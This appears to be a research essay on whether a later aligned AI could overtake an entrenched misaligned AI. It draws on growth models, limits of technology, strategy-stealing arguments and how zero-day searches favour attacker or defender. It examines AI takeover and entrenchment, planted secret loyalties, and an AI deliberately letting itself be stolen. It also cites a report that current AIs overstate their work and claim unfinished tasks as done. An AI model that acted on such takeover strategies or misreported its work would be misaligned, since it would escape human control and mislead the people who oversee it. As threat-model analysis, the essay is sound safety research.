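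Leads can also grow because one side reinvests more. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start equal and could each grow at a continuous rate of 80 percent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output after two years, and its advantage keeps growing at the same rate. An aligned challenger would have to provide for people, while a misaligned incumbent might spend nothing on them. This handicap would be smaller if the challenger's people kept their present living standards and reinvested the extra output. In Binder's model of the transition, holding consumption at today's level lets an economy reinvest almost 90 percent of its output by the fourth year. If the challenger's people instead consumed a fixed share of output, the handicap would be permanent.

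A small economy can still overtake a large one if it grows much faster. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital while everyone else owns $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would own $512 trillion after nine months. But this example assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow and that the company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI. A challenger would have neither advantage. If it started at 1/400 of the incumbent's size and grew only as fast as the incumbent, it would stay at 1/400.

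### When a lead feeds itself

In the models discussed so far, each side's growth rate depends on its own size or savings. In Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND, advantages in technology, deployment and hardware reinforce each other. Sytsma uses the model to study when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. Sytsma calls a lasting lead a decisive economic advantage, meaning that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

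The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap (x) is the difference in how good their AI systems are, the deployment gap (z) is the difference in how widely they use them, and the hardware gap (h) is the difference in the computing and other infrastructure they have to run them on. All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

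dx/dt = λ₁x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μy + λ₃h

Here y is the income gap, which depends on the other gaps and on how quickly investment responds to them. Each of the three λ terms describes how one gap would change by itself. If λ₁ is −0.14, followers copy the leader's technology fast enough to halve the logarithmic gap about every five years. Halving a logarithm means taking a square root, so a 100-fold technology lead would shrink to 10-fold in five years and about threefold in ten. A positive λ₁ represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI and the gap widens by itself.

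The other terms describe how one gap affects another. The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it widely (β), and better AI gets more use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), while a hardware shortage limits deployment (τ).

These connections can make a lead grow even when technology leaks to the follower. In one loop, use and improvement reinforce each other. This loop widens the lead when hardware is plentiful and βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. If both λ values are −0.2, their product is 0.04, so β and ρ of 0.25 each are enough. In another loop, the leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns from that use and earns still more. Scarce hardware can protect the leader here, because the leader can afford to expand its supply and the follower can't.

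When any of these loops dominates, the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides grows exponentially. Each time that logarithm doubles, the ratio is squared, so a fivefold lead becomes 25-fold and then 625-fold. This happens partly because the equations are linear. RAND notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would instead level off at a very large but finite size.

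### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. Leaders had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, investment responded either quickly or slowly, and the other values were drawn at random from wide ranges. In each of the eight combinations of head start and investment speed, about 20 percent of runs converged, meaning that the leader's advantage would eventually disappear. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was growing slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher at the end. Longer head starts and faster investment made a 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how many runs converged.

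These percentages are shares of a chosen set of assumptions and don't measure how likely each outcome is. The simulation sampled every value in a range equally often, and the range for λ₁ ran from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had an explosion. The gap reached 100-fold in roughly 78 percent of the runs with an explosion and about 5 percent of those without one. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a one in ten chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time.

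The top of the λ₁ range depends on a guess about how much of the leader's speed-up survives imitation by followers. Sytsma started from estimates that automated research could speed up software progress about fourfold, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation. The leader would get no lasting boost if imitation were complete, and a boost four times as large if it could prevent imitation altogether.

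Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after falling behind. Whenever a run that was heading for a 100-fold gap first reached a fivefold gap, the simulation applied one of two policies and kept it in place. Denial limits the leader's access to computing, supply chains and new infrastructure. Containment limits the leader's markets abroad, so that it learns and earns less from deployment. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20:

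| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, without one | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without one | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, so a λ₁ of 0.3 falls only to 0.24 and the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. In those runs, strong denial delayed the 100-fold gap by a little over a year on average, though it worked about a quarter of the time if it began well before the fivefold mark. Without an explosion, strong denial can weaken the feedback loops enough for the lead to start shrinking. But only about 80 runs reached a 100-fold gap without an explosion, so the 93 percent figure comes from a small and unusual group.

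A challenger would find it much harder to cut off a leader's supplies than a rival state does today. Export controls work when the follower or its allies own something the leader needs, and an incumbent that controls most of the world's industry may need very little from outside. The incumbent could more easily cut off the challenger's chips and materials. Sabotage might have some of the same effects as export controls, but it would be closer to an attack than to trade policy.

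The RAND model also leaves out loss of control, because it assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. It doesn't model war, alliances or explicit trade in goods either. Its leader and follower are ordinary economies competing over income, and a 100-fold income gap need not mean a 100-fold military advantage. The follower catches up mainly through a negative λ₁, whose lower limit comes from studies of how fast commercial knowledge loses its value. The companies in those studies file patents, sell products and lose staff to competitors. An incumbent that did none of this would probably leak knowledge more slowly, so the share of runs that converge probably overstates a challenger's chances.

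## Could a later AI catch up in technology?

A challenger could make the same discoveries as the incumbent even if the incumbent kept them secret. If the number of possible discoveries is limited, the incumbent will eventually run short of new ones while the challenger still has many left to make, and the gap will close. Nick Bostrom calls the end of this process technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has developed nearly all the technology that physics allows. Everyone who reaches this state has much the same technology, regardless of when they reach it.

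### Why a technological lead would shrink

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe the payoff from research with a number, r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, technology doubles r times. If AI does the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. As a field nears a physical limit, r must eventually fall below 1, so accelerating growth eventually slows and technology follows an S-shaped curve.

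The same number indicates how far behind a challenger would be. If the incumbent has done 100 times as much research, its technology is better by a factor of 100^r, where r is the number's average value over the stretch of progress between them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts r at about 1.2 for AI software, which would make the incumbent's software about 250 times as efficient. If r fell to 0.5, the advantage would be tenfold, and at 0.1 it would be only 1.6-fold. So a challenger could do far less research than the incumbent and still nearly catch up, provided it reaches the flat part of the curve, where more research adds little.

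A head start would also matter less as technology nears its maximum. Suppose two AIs follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve a year apart, and their technology doubles every three months in the early stages. The leader's technology level is at first 16 times the follower's. That ratio falls to 8.5 when the leader reaches half the maximum, to less than 2 a year later, and to 1.06 a year after that. A challenger with little computing power would climb more slowly, but the incumbent would have almost no room left to improve.

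Technological maturity also has a disadvantage for the challenger. While technology is still improving, a small project might discover a weapon that the incumbent has overlooked. Once both sides have nearly every possible technology, the challenger can no longer hope for such a discovery.

### How high is the ceiling?

The best available estimates concern AI itself. They use effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much each of three sources could still add:

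| Source of improvement | Remaining room | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About a trillionfold | How efficiently any system can learn |
| Chip technology | About a millionfold | The energy needed to erase a bit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 100,000-fold | Sunlight reaching Earth |
| Chip production in space | A further billionfold | The sun's total output |

The software estimate starts from the human brain. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, while training the first AI to match top human experts might take 10^29, so software would have to become 100,000 times more efficient to match the brain. It could then improve further, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution searched blindly for the brain's design. Davidson and Houlden guess that such factors add another four to ten powers of ten. These guesses came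 from interviews, and one of the two later called them "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable.

The estimate for chips is firmer because it is based on Landauer's limit, a result in physics that allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for today's chips. Present methods of making chips could probably achieve only about 200 times today's efficiency, so most of the millionfold gain would require new methods.

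The faster the intelligence explosion, the sooner software would reach its ceiling. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year from hardware and software together. If software alone kept up that pace, a trillionfold improvement would take 12 years. At ten times the pace, it would take about 14 months. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest a theoretical maximum of about one doubling a day, at which it would take about six weeks. These times ignore the slowdown as software nears its ceiling.

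Software progress might also stall much earlier. In one of their scenarios, a rapid software explosion fades after a thousandfold gain, which they equate with the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3. Further progress then has to wait for better chips, which take many months to bring into production and make in large numbers, and for more chip factories, which take years to build.

Technological maturity extends beyond AI to spacecraft, materials and weapons, which all require physical experiments. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman stresses the coming growth from millions of scientists and engineers to the equivalent of billions or trillions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds technology back. If experiments are the bottleneck, the incumbent would take longer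 to reach maturity, and its larger stock of laboratories would keep it ahead for longer.

Some abilities may have no practical ceiling. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could exceed the limit by an unknown amount. Search may have no ceiling either, because an AI can usually find more flaws in a large program, or a better plan for a long campaign, by searching longer, and it will never exhaust the possibilities. Extra computing power therefore stays useful after search methods stop improving, and the AI with more chips would keep its advantage even over an equally clever opponent.

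### The reply that resources decide

Software and chip designs are knowledge, which a challenger can rediscover or steal. Chip production also depends on owning factories, minerals and energy. Once two AIs have both reached the limits of software and chip design, their computing power is proportional to the physical resources they own.

Otto (2023) argued in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that aligning one powerful AI would not make people safe, because somebody could always build a misaligned one later. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in a forum comment. He wrote that an aligned AI able to do research and run industry and security forces could advance to the technological frontier and build an industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. Any later AI, he argued, would then face an insurmountable disadvantage "just from the gap in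 resources, even if it catches up technologically."

Shulman considered the weapons a small attacker might use to beat a large defender. Physical barriers, detection and sterilization could block biological weapons completely. A very wealthy defender could probably find and fix any zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the defender) before a poor attacker could use it. It could also meet each nuclear attack with millions of drones and interceptors. If physics did allow a weapon that a tiny group could use to destroy a vast civilization, the civilization would discover it first and could enforce a ban.

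He wanted to show that an aligned AI could keep the world safe from misaligned latecomers. But his argument doesn't depend on the defender's goals, so by the same reasoning, a misaligned AI that arrived first would be safe from aligned latecomers.

In some ways the argument applies better to a misaligned incumbent. Shulman considered the objection that the public would be slow to accept a powerful AI expanding into space, and that an aligned AI would have to respect their fears. He replied that rival states would face pressure to expand quickly or strike deals. A misaligned incumbent wouldn't need anyone's permission. Biological weapons also wouldn't threaten it, except where it still relied on human workers.

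The argument assumes that the incumbent has reached the technological frontier and had time to build, and that its copies don't fight each other.

The most questionable assumption is that a resource advantage protects the incumbent in every domain. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states what it calls the single domain theorem: if an attacker can win in one domain, and victory there is enough for takeover, then its target's defenses in other domains don't matter. The article is about misaligned AIs attacking human society, but the same logic would apply to a challenger attacking the incumbent. A flaw shared by all the incumbent's copies might let a small attacker disable it, however many factories it owned. Whether one such victory would be enough depends heavily on how far the incumbent has spread. Disabling one network might bring down an incumbent confined to a few data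 centers on Earth, but one spread across the solar system could probably survive the loss.

### Claiming the sun

In his Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson explains how territory could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country's technology has raised its share of world output to 90 percent. When it reaches the limits of technology, it stops improving and the others catch up, so its share falls back. But if it has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, the others can copy all its machines and still have only a tenth of the energy to run them.

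Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an AI that collected a thousandth of the sun's output would have more than a million times as much energy as the planet receives from sunlight.

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of space, since the rest of the world would see what was happening and compete. An incumbent AI might not face that competition. If it expanded while no challenger existed, its claim would be the only one, and a later AI would have to take any share by force.

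A Dyson swarm is a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the sun, each of which would power the mining and manufacturing of more. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which mining the material takes 31 years, with 99 percent of it mined in the last four. The article estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, but calls this range a subjective judgment. One commenter argued that a seed colony that doubled in size every month would need only about four years. Another was skeptical of the whole idea because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist.

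Catching up would be expensive for a late starter. In one model, a swarm's collecting area grows about 80-fold in its first four years. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival that started four years later would need $40 billion to match it.

The author also thinks a weaker power could overtake a stronger one by moving into space first, perhaps disguised as an asteroid-mining company, and gives this about a 20 percent chance of working, though not for long. A challenger might try this if the incumbent had neglected space. But it would need to build launch sites and mount a large industrial effort without the incumbent noticing, and the incumbent would have the same reasons to go to space first.

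Whether the incumbent would already have claimed the sun depends on how fast its industry doubles. By Forethought's figures, solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy that the world economy now uses, and capturing all the sun's output would multiply that by another billion. (Binder's figures for covering only the land are nearer 330-fold.) An incumbent that starts with today's energy supply therefore needs about 12 doublings to reach the limit on Earth and 41 to reach the limit for the sun:

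| Industry doubles every | Time to reach Earth's limit | Time to collect all the sun's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years | 14 years | 50 years |
| 8 months | 8 years | 28 years |
| 4 months | 4 years | 14 years |
| 1 month | 1 year | 3.5 years |

Davidson guessed that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AI could do all human work, which is close to the top row. The early doublings could be slower still. According to *The industrial explosion*, growth would probably begin with AI directing human workers, whose efficiency is limited, before fully automated factories took over. Rare materials or waste heat could also slow the growth of a swarm. But the incumbent would be far ahead long before it finished the swarm, since it would control a thousandth of the sun's output ten doublings before the end.

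### How long would the challenger have?

The challenger's best opportunity comes after it catches up in technology and before the incumbent becomes too large to fight. Suppose the incumbent's software reaches its ceiling 14 months after its takeoff begins, and a challenger starts a year later and improves equally fast. The challenger then catches up in software 26 months after the incumbent's takeoff began. Suppose also that the incumbent's industry starts growing immediately, and that the challenger has no hope once that industry has grown a thousandfold. That threshold is arbitrary, and the real one could be much lower.

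If industry doubles every 1.2 years, the incumbent reaches the threshold after 12 years, and the challenger has nearly ten years to act. If it doubles every four months, the challenger has about 14 months. If it doubles every month, the incumbent crosses the threshold 16 months before the challenger catches up.

Fast software progress and fast industrial growth would probably happen together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a rapid scenario in which a large software explosion improves technology enough to remove many of the usual delays in building chips and factories. This would leave the challenger little or no time to catch up. The challenger would have more time in their scenario where software stalls after a thousandfold gain. It could match the incumbent's software within months and then have years before new factories made much difference, although the incumbent would own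 most of the existing chips throughout.

A challenger that appeared much later would have far less time. If it began ten years after the incumbent, it would be too late at every doubling time in the table except the slowest, where it would have about ten months.

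## Does the starting share of resources fix the final share?

Suppose a challenger has matched the incumbent's technology and owns 1 percent of the world's resources. By one argument, it will end up with about 1 percent of the future, so the incumbent will keep its lead without crushing the challenger. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, made this argument for the opposite case, where people control 99 percent of resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 percent. He assumed that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. Their influence would have to be flexible enough for them to decide later what they want from the future, because they don't yet know.

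The assumption looks reasonable for most ways of getting rich, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as a misaligned one and use the profits for different ends. Christiano had no clean argument for harder cases, but he thought the assumption was plausible enough to be a default. He also listed eleven ways it could fail.

### Why equal players should get equal shares

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about two-player games in which both players have the same moves available, with the same results, and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a guaranteed win. The proof doesn't show what a good strategy is, and it fails for chess, where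 having to move can be a disadvantage. It also doesn't help a latecomer, since the argument works only for the first player.

Christiano's version relies on a different result, from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, and the players' shares of a prize always add up to 1. The games are symmetric, so a player's share depends on the actions and not on who the player is. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the shares. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average if it knows how its opponents choose their actions.

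To see why, let k be 100. The coalition has 99 percent of the players and splits into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing group. Each group copies the opponent's strategy, including any randomization, but makes its own random draws. All 100 groups are then the same size and play the same way, so each gets 1 percent on average, however good the opponent's strategy is.

### When the misaligned AI holds the 99 percent

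If the misaligned incumbent holds 99 percent of resources and the aligned challenger holds 1 percent, the incumbent can use the same trick to keep the challenger from ending up with more than 1 percent. The challenger can't guarantee that it will keep even that share. It could expect to if the incumbent's resources competed as 99 separate groups, but an incumbent that can act as one has no reason to split them up.

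One of Taylor's examples shows how badly a minority can do. Every player names a number between 1 and a million. Those who named the most popular number divide the prize equally, and everyone else gets nothing. A majority acting together picks a number at random, and all its members name it. An outsider has one chance in a million of naming the same number, so the outsiders together can expect at most a millionth of the prize. Taylor concludes that no general strategy can protect a minority.

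To win this way, the majority has to agree on a number and keep it secret. Ninety-nine independent human groups would have trouble doing that, whereas an incumbent made up of copies of one model would only need to send a message. Taylor doubts that a large coalition could keep the secret, because a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. A challenger that learned the number could name it too and get its 1 percent back.

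Disrupting the majority's communications might also help a challenger. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which everyone else joins forces against one player. It calculates separate values for allies who can communicate fully and allies who can do so only partly. A challenger that could cut the links between the incumbent's copies would face something more like a divided majority.

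Outside such games, a united majority can attack. In a summary posted under Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah notes that people with 99 percent of resources could end up with more than that by coordinating to shut down any misaligned AI. An incumbent could do the same to a challenger without having to negotiate a treaty first.

Christiano also recognized that some strategies work only for the larger side. For example, preferring to work with those who share your values helps more when those values are common. A majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse isn't always true. A challenger with 1 percent of resources could copy anything a hundredth of the incumbent could do alone, but not a project that takes a tenth of the world's industry. Its share would also shrink if growth favored the larger side.

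*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the contest to one between hedge funds. A fund that has lost a tenth of its money to a rival can divide the rest into nine funds of the rival's size and have each make the same kinds of trades as the rival. But it has to know what the rival is doing and be able to do the same. Nobody could beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human Go players, just by learning that it searches through huge numbers of possible moves. A challenger short of computing power might likewise fully understand the incumbent's plan and still be unable to carry it out.

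In some historical conflicts, the losing side couldn't copy the winner's methods in time. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, a 2026 essay on historical analogies, describes the Battle of Hastings in 1066, where a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated the army of a much larger kingdom. The English military was poorly adapted to fighting the Normans' combination of cavalry and other arms. The Normans then reorganized landholding, law and church offices so that power stayed with them. A small force with better methods can therefore win lasting control of a much larger country. But the incumbent AI has had longer to develop its methods, so it is more likely than the challenger to have the better ones.

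### The handicaps of being aligned

In a poll attached to Christiano's post, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. The median was 28 percent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 75 percent.

Christiano considered the alignment problem itself the most important way for the assumption to fail. If every very capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good plan only for someone who wanted paperclips. An aligned challenger has by definition overcome this problem, but it may be at a disadvantage as a result. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two sources of disadvantage. The first is the extra difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what people want, which better research could reduce. The second is what people want, which would remain a disadvantage even if aligning an AI took no extra effort.

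People still have to check AI systems' work today. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. A challenger's most important tasks would be large and difficult, so its people would have to spend time and computing power checking the work.

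Carlsmith's examples of the second disadvantage include refusing to lie or steal, avoiding strategies that cause suffering, and stopping to reflect when a less cautious rival would go ahead. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggests that a misaligned AI might use cruel methods on purpose, so that an aligned one couldn't copy them. Christiano was unsure whether that is possible.

An aligned AI also has to protect people, which a rival could exploit by threatening them. Christiano notes that people may also have to survive so that they can decide how the AI's influence is used. As a last resort, he thinks people could go into some kind of storage and be revived later, though most would hate it. He adds that machines are vulnerable too, since they depend on complex infrastructure. But the incumbent and the challenger share that weakness, and only the challenger also has to protect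 people.

An opponent can also persuade the people an aligned AI serves. Christiano writes that if an AI's goal is to do "whatever Paul wants", an opponent can try to change what Paul wants instead of killing him. Cutting Paul off from the rest of the world would protect him, but most people would not want to live like that.

### Who does the planning?

Christiano wanted to build an aligned AI that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and leaves people in control. Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano's argument is that such an AI probably couldn't compete with one that plans for itself. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI might see that the opponent was getting better positions but be unable to stop it without handing every decision to an AI that simply tried to win. Similarly, an aligned AI that waits for people to recognize a good plan can't use plans that people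 can't understand.

Christiano replied that the aligned AI would search for good strategies using the same methods as its rival, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. But it would aim for resources that are useful for many purposes and ask people later what to do with them. If people expected the rival's resources to turn out more useful, their AI would go after those instead.

His answer works well for chips, energy and land, which everyone knows are valuable. It is less convincing for the other resources Wei Dai mentions, such as strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop, because recognizing their value may require the long-term planning that people are bad at. The two also disagreed about whether people can safely put off their decisions. Wei Dai thought people might have to make some decisions early, as measured by how much an AI has computed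 rather than by the clock. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, answered that most computation would not use up the available time, and that only thinking about how to bargain with others would.

People could make their AI faster by handing over more control. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists a lack of human trust as one reason good AIs might fail to stop bad ones. One of the few remedies Byrnes thinks might work is a friendly AI that people cannot correct. People might be especially reluctant to agree to that after another AI has already seized control.

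But fear of losing can also make people less cautious. The US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 stresses the risks of not moving fast enough, and the Center for a New American Security (2026), a think tank, calls the urgency of recent US policy appropriate. If the people overseeing a challenger reasoned the same way, they would approve its plans more quickly and be less likely to notice if it wasn't aligned.

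Some goals are also easier to turn into plans than others. Finnveden groups together several failures from Christiano's list that favor simple, easily checked goals. It is easier to train an AI to pursue such goals, to build institutions around them and to get many agents to cooperate on them. An incumbent that wants as many paperclips as possible can count them, while the people a challenger serves may disagree about what they want or change their minds.

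AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines how such handicaps might combine in a scenario where an aligned AI with American backing faces two allied misaligned AIs. The misaligned AIs would probably lose an all-out war, but the aligned AI still settles for 25 percent of space while they take 50 and 25 percent. It wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and like the people it represents, it prefers a small share to the risk of losing everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the organization, found the story a little too fast and too optimistic, but said events like these often happen in its role-playing exercises.

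### Handicaps an incumbent might have

An incumbent that builds a more capable successor risks that the successor won't share its goals. Carlsmith notes that some agents might not mind if their successors had different values, and so wouldn't spend resources preventing it. An incumbent that did mind would have to spend resources on checks, much as the people behind a challenger would, although it might be far better at checking.

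Having a larger share of resources can also be a disadvantage. Finnveden points out in his comment on Christiano's list that small groups have less reason to contribute to things that benefit everyone, such as reducing the risk of a shared catastrophe, but benefit from them just as much. For example, a challenger could leave asteroid defense to the incumbent, but not keeping the air clean, since the incumbent may not need clean air.

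A majority can even lose a symmetric game, as a reader of Taylor's post discovered. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more popular color pay a dollar each, and the others divide the money. Two allies who choose different colors always beat the other three together. If the three all choose blue, four players pay a total of $4 to the one who chose red, and the allies are $3 ahead. If the three split two and one, three players pay a total of $3 to the other two, and the allies are 50 cents ahead. But this only helps a challenger that is already large. An incumbent that controlled 99 percent of the players and knew its opponent's strategy could still secure 99 percent of the prize.

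The incumbent's ignorance of the challenger's strategy may be a better opportunity. The copying argument requires the incumbent to know what the challenger is doing, and a hidden challenger wouldn't reveal it. But Christiano's reply about using the same search methods applies here too, and the incumbent can search with far more computing power. Carlsmith doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If he is right, a challenger's prospects would depend on whether it could choose where to fight.

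The incumbent's goals also matter. Carlsmith worries most about "locust-like" values, which favor growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An AI with these values might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Others wouldn't do the same, because they want to use the galaxy for something, and they couldn't get such an AI to agree to slow down. A reader of the talk was less worried and put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at about 80 percent.

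### What would a coalition add?

Suppose that ten aligned AIs each control 1 percent of resources and the incumbent controls 90 percent. Together they could carry out projects that none could manage alone, such as building a large chip factory. It is less clear that they should attack together. In the ratio version of the contest success function, each side's chance of winning is its effort raised to some power, divided by the sum of both sides' efforts raised to that power. The higher the power, the more an advantage in resources matters. The table compares one joint attempt with ten separate ones, assuming the incumbent uses all its resources each time and a single success is enough.

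| Power | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten separate attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10.5% |
| ½ | 25% | 63% |

The coalition should pool its resources in the first case and split up in the last. A search for one overlooked weakness may be closer to the last case, because a small team can find it by luck. The figures for separate attempts are too high if the incumbent learns from each failure or if the ten AIs share weaknesses.

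The members would also have to trust one another, even if they served rival governments. Christiano expected groups with different preferences to reach efficient agreements eventually, but Wei Dai thought coordination might remain hard. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a common reason for optimism, that AIs could establish trust by inspecting each other's code. Aligned AIs could do this too if their people let outsiders inspect the code, though the people themselves would be harder to check.

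The coalition's members might not all have to be perfectly aligned. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition between several misaligned AIs can serve a user nearly as well as an aligned AI would. This works if some weighted mixture of the AIs' goals comes close to what the user wants, which is more likely when the AIs are more varied. However, the AIs in that model compete to influence the user, whereas some members of a wartime coalition might be able to seize power instead. Even well-aligned members could cause trouble as a group, since Bariach and Law (2026) warn in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that making each model behave well isn't enough once many of them work together.

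A larger coalition also gives the incumbent more chances to infiltrate it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Their paper is about small groups of people seizing power, but an incumbent could plant such loyalties too. If each of ten members had an independent 5 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance of at least one disloyal member would be about 40 percent, and one might be enough to reveal the coalition's plans.

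Stealing the incumbent's technology could help a challenger catch up, but it could also give the incumbent influence over the challenger. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of the misaligned AIs deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The Chinese AI that studies the copy is also misaligned, and the two merge into a single entity so that neither can betray the other. Aligned AIs would not want to join the incumbent, but they would have to judge whether a stolen copy was safe to use, and the copy might be capable enough to deceive them.

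## Could a defender find and fix every software flaw first?

A much smaller challenger might disable the incumbent with one zero-day, a flaw the incumbent had missed. The incumbent's main protection is to find the flaw first, so its security depends heavily on how thoroughly it can search its own code.

### What happens when both sides search harder

The paper in which Garfinkel and Dafoe discussed the Maginot Line also has a model of this search. A program contains N flaws. The attacker searches with effort A and the defender with effort D, in units that each find one flaw on average. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the two sides find flaws independently of each other, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws (until one side has found all N):

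A × (N − D)/N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard, so that each independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100p(1 − p) on average. The chance that there is at least one is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws on average | Chance of at least one |
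|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side has found half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who has already found a growing share of the flaws the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

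Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching does little good because an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaws. The first row of the table supports his argument, since a defender that has found a tenth of the flaws removes only a tenth of what the attacker finds.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find "significant majorities" of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. That seems too optimistic if the attacker needs only one flaw. Even when a defender has found 95 percent of the flaws, an equally diligent attacker still has a 99 percent chance of finding a way in.

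If the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker has to find only two to expect one that works. The attacker has to find 10 if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. Searching therefore makes the defender little safer until the search is nearly complete.

Finding the rest of the flaws might not be very difficult. In the model, each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, until none remain. More realistically, each round of searching probably finds a fixed fraction of the flaws that remain. If that fraction is half, finding 95 percent takes a little over four rounds and finding 99.99 percent takes a little over thirteen. A defender with ample resources could easily put in three times the effort, although the last flaws are likely to be harder to find than the first.

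Layers of protection also help the defender. Mozilla explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that its Firefox browser runs each website in a separate sandbox, so an attacker has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four different Windows zero-days. Suppose a system has three layers with 100 flaws each, and the attacker needs a usable flaw in every layer. When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker's chance of success is 25 percent, compared with 63 percent against a single layer. When each side finds 99.9 percent, it is less than 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent.

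### When one side is richer or smarter

Attackers do better in the upper half of the table only because both sides are searching harder together. If the attacker's effort stays the same, every additional flaw the defender finds leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. An incumbent's situation is closer to this second case, because it can increase its defensive effort and the challenger can't match the increase.

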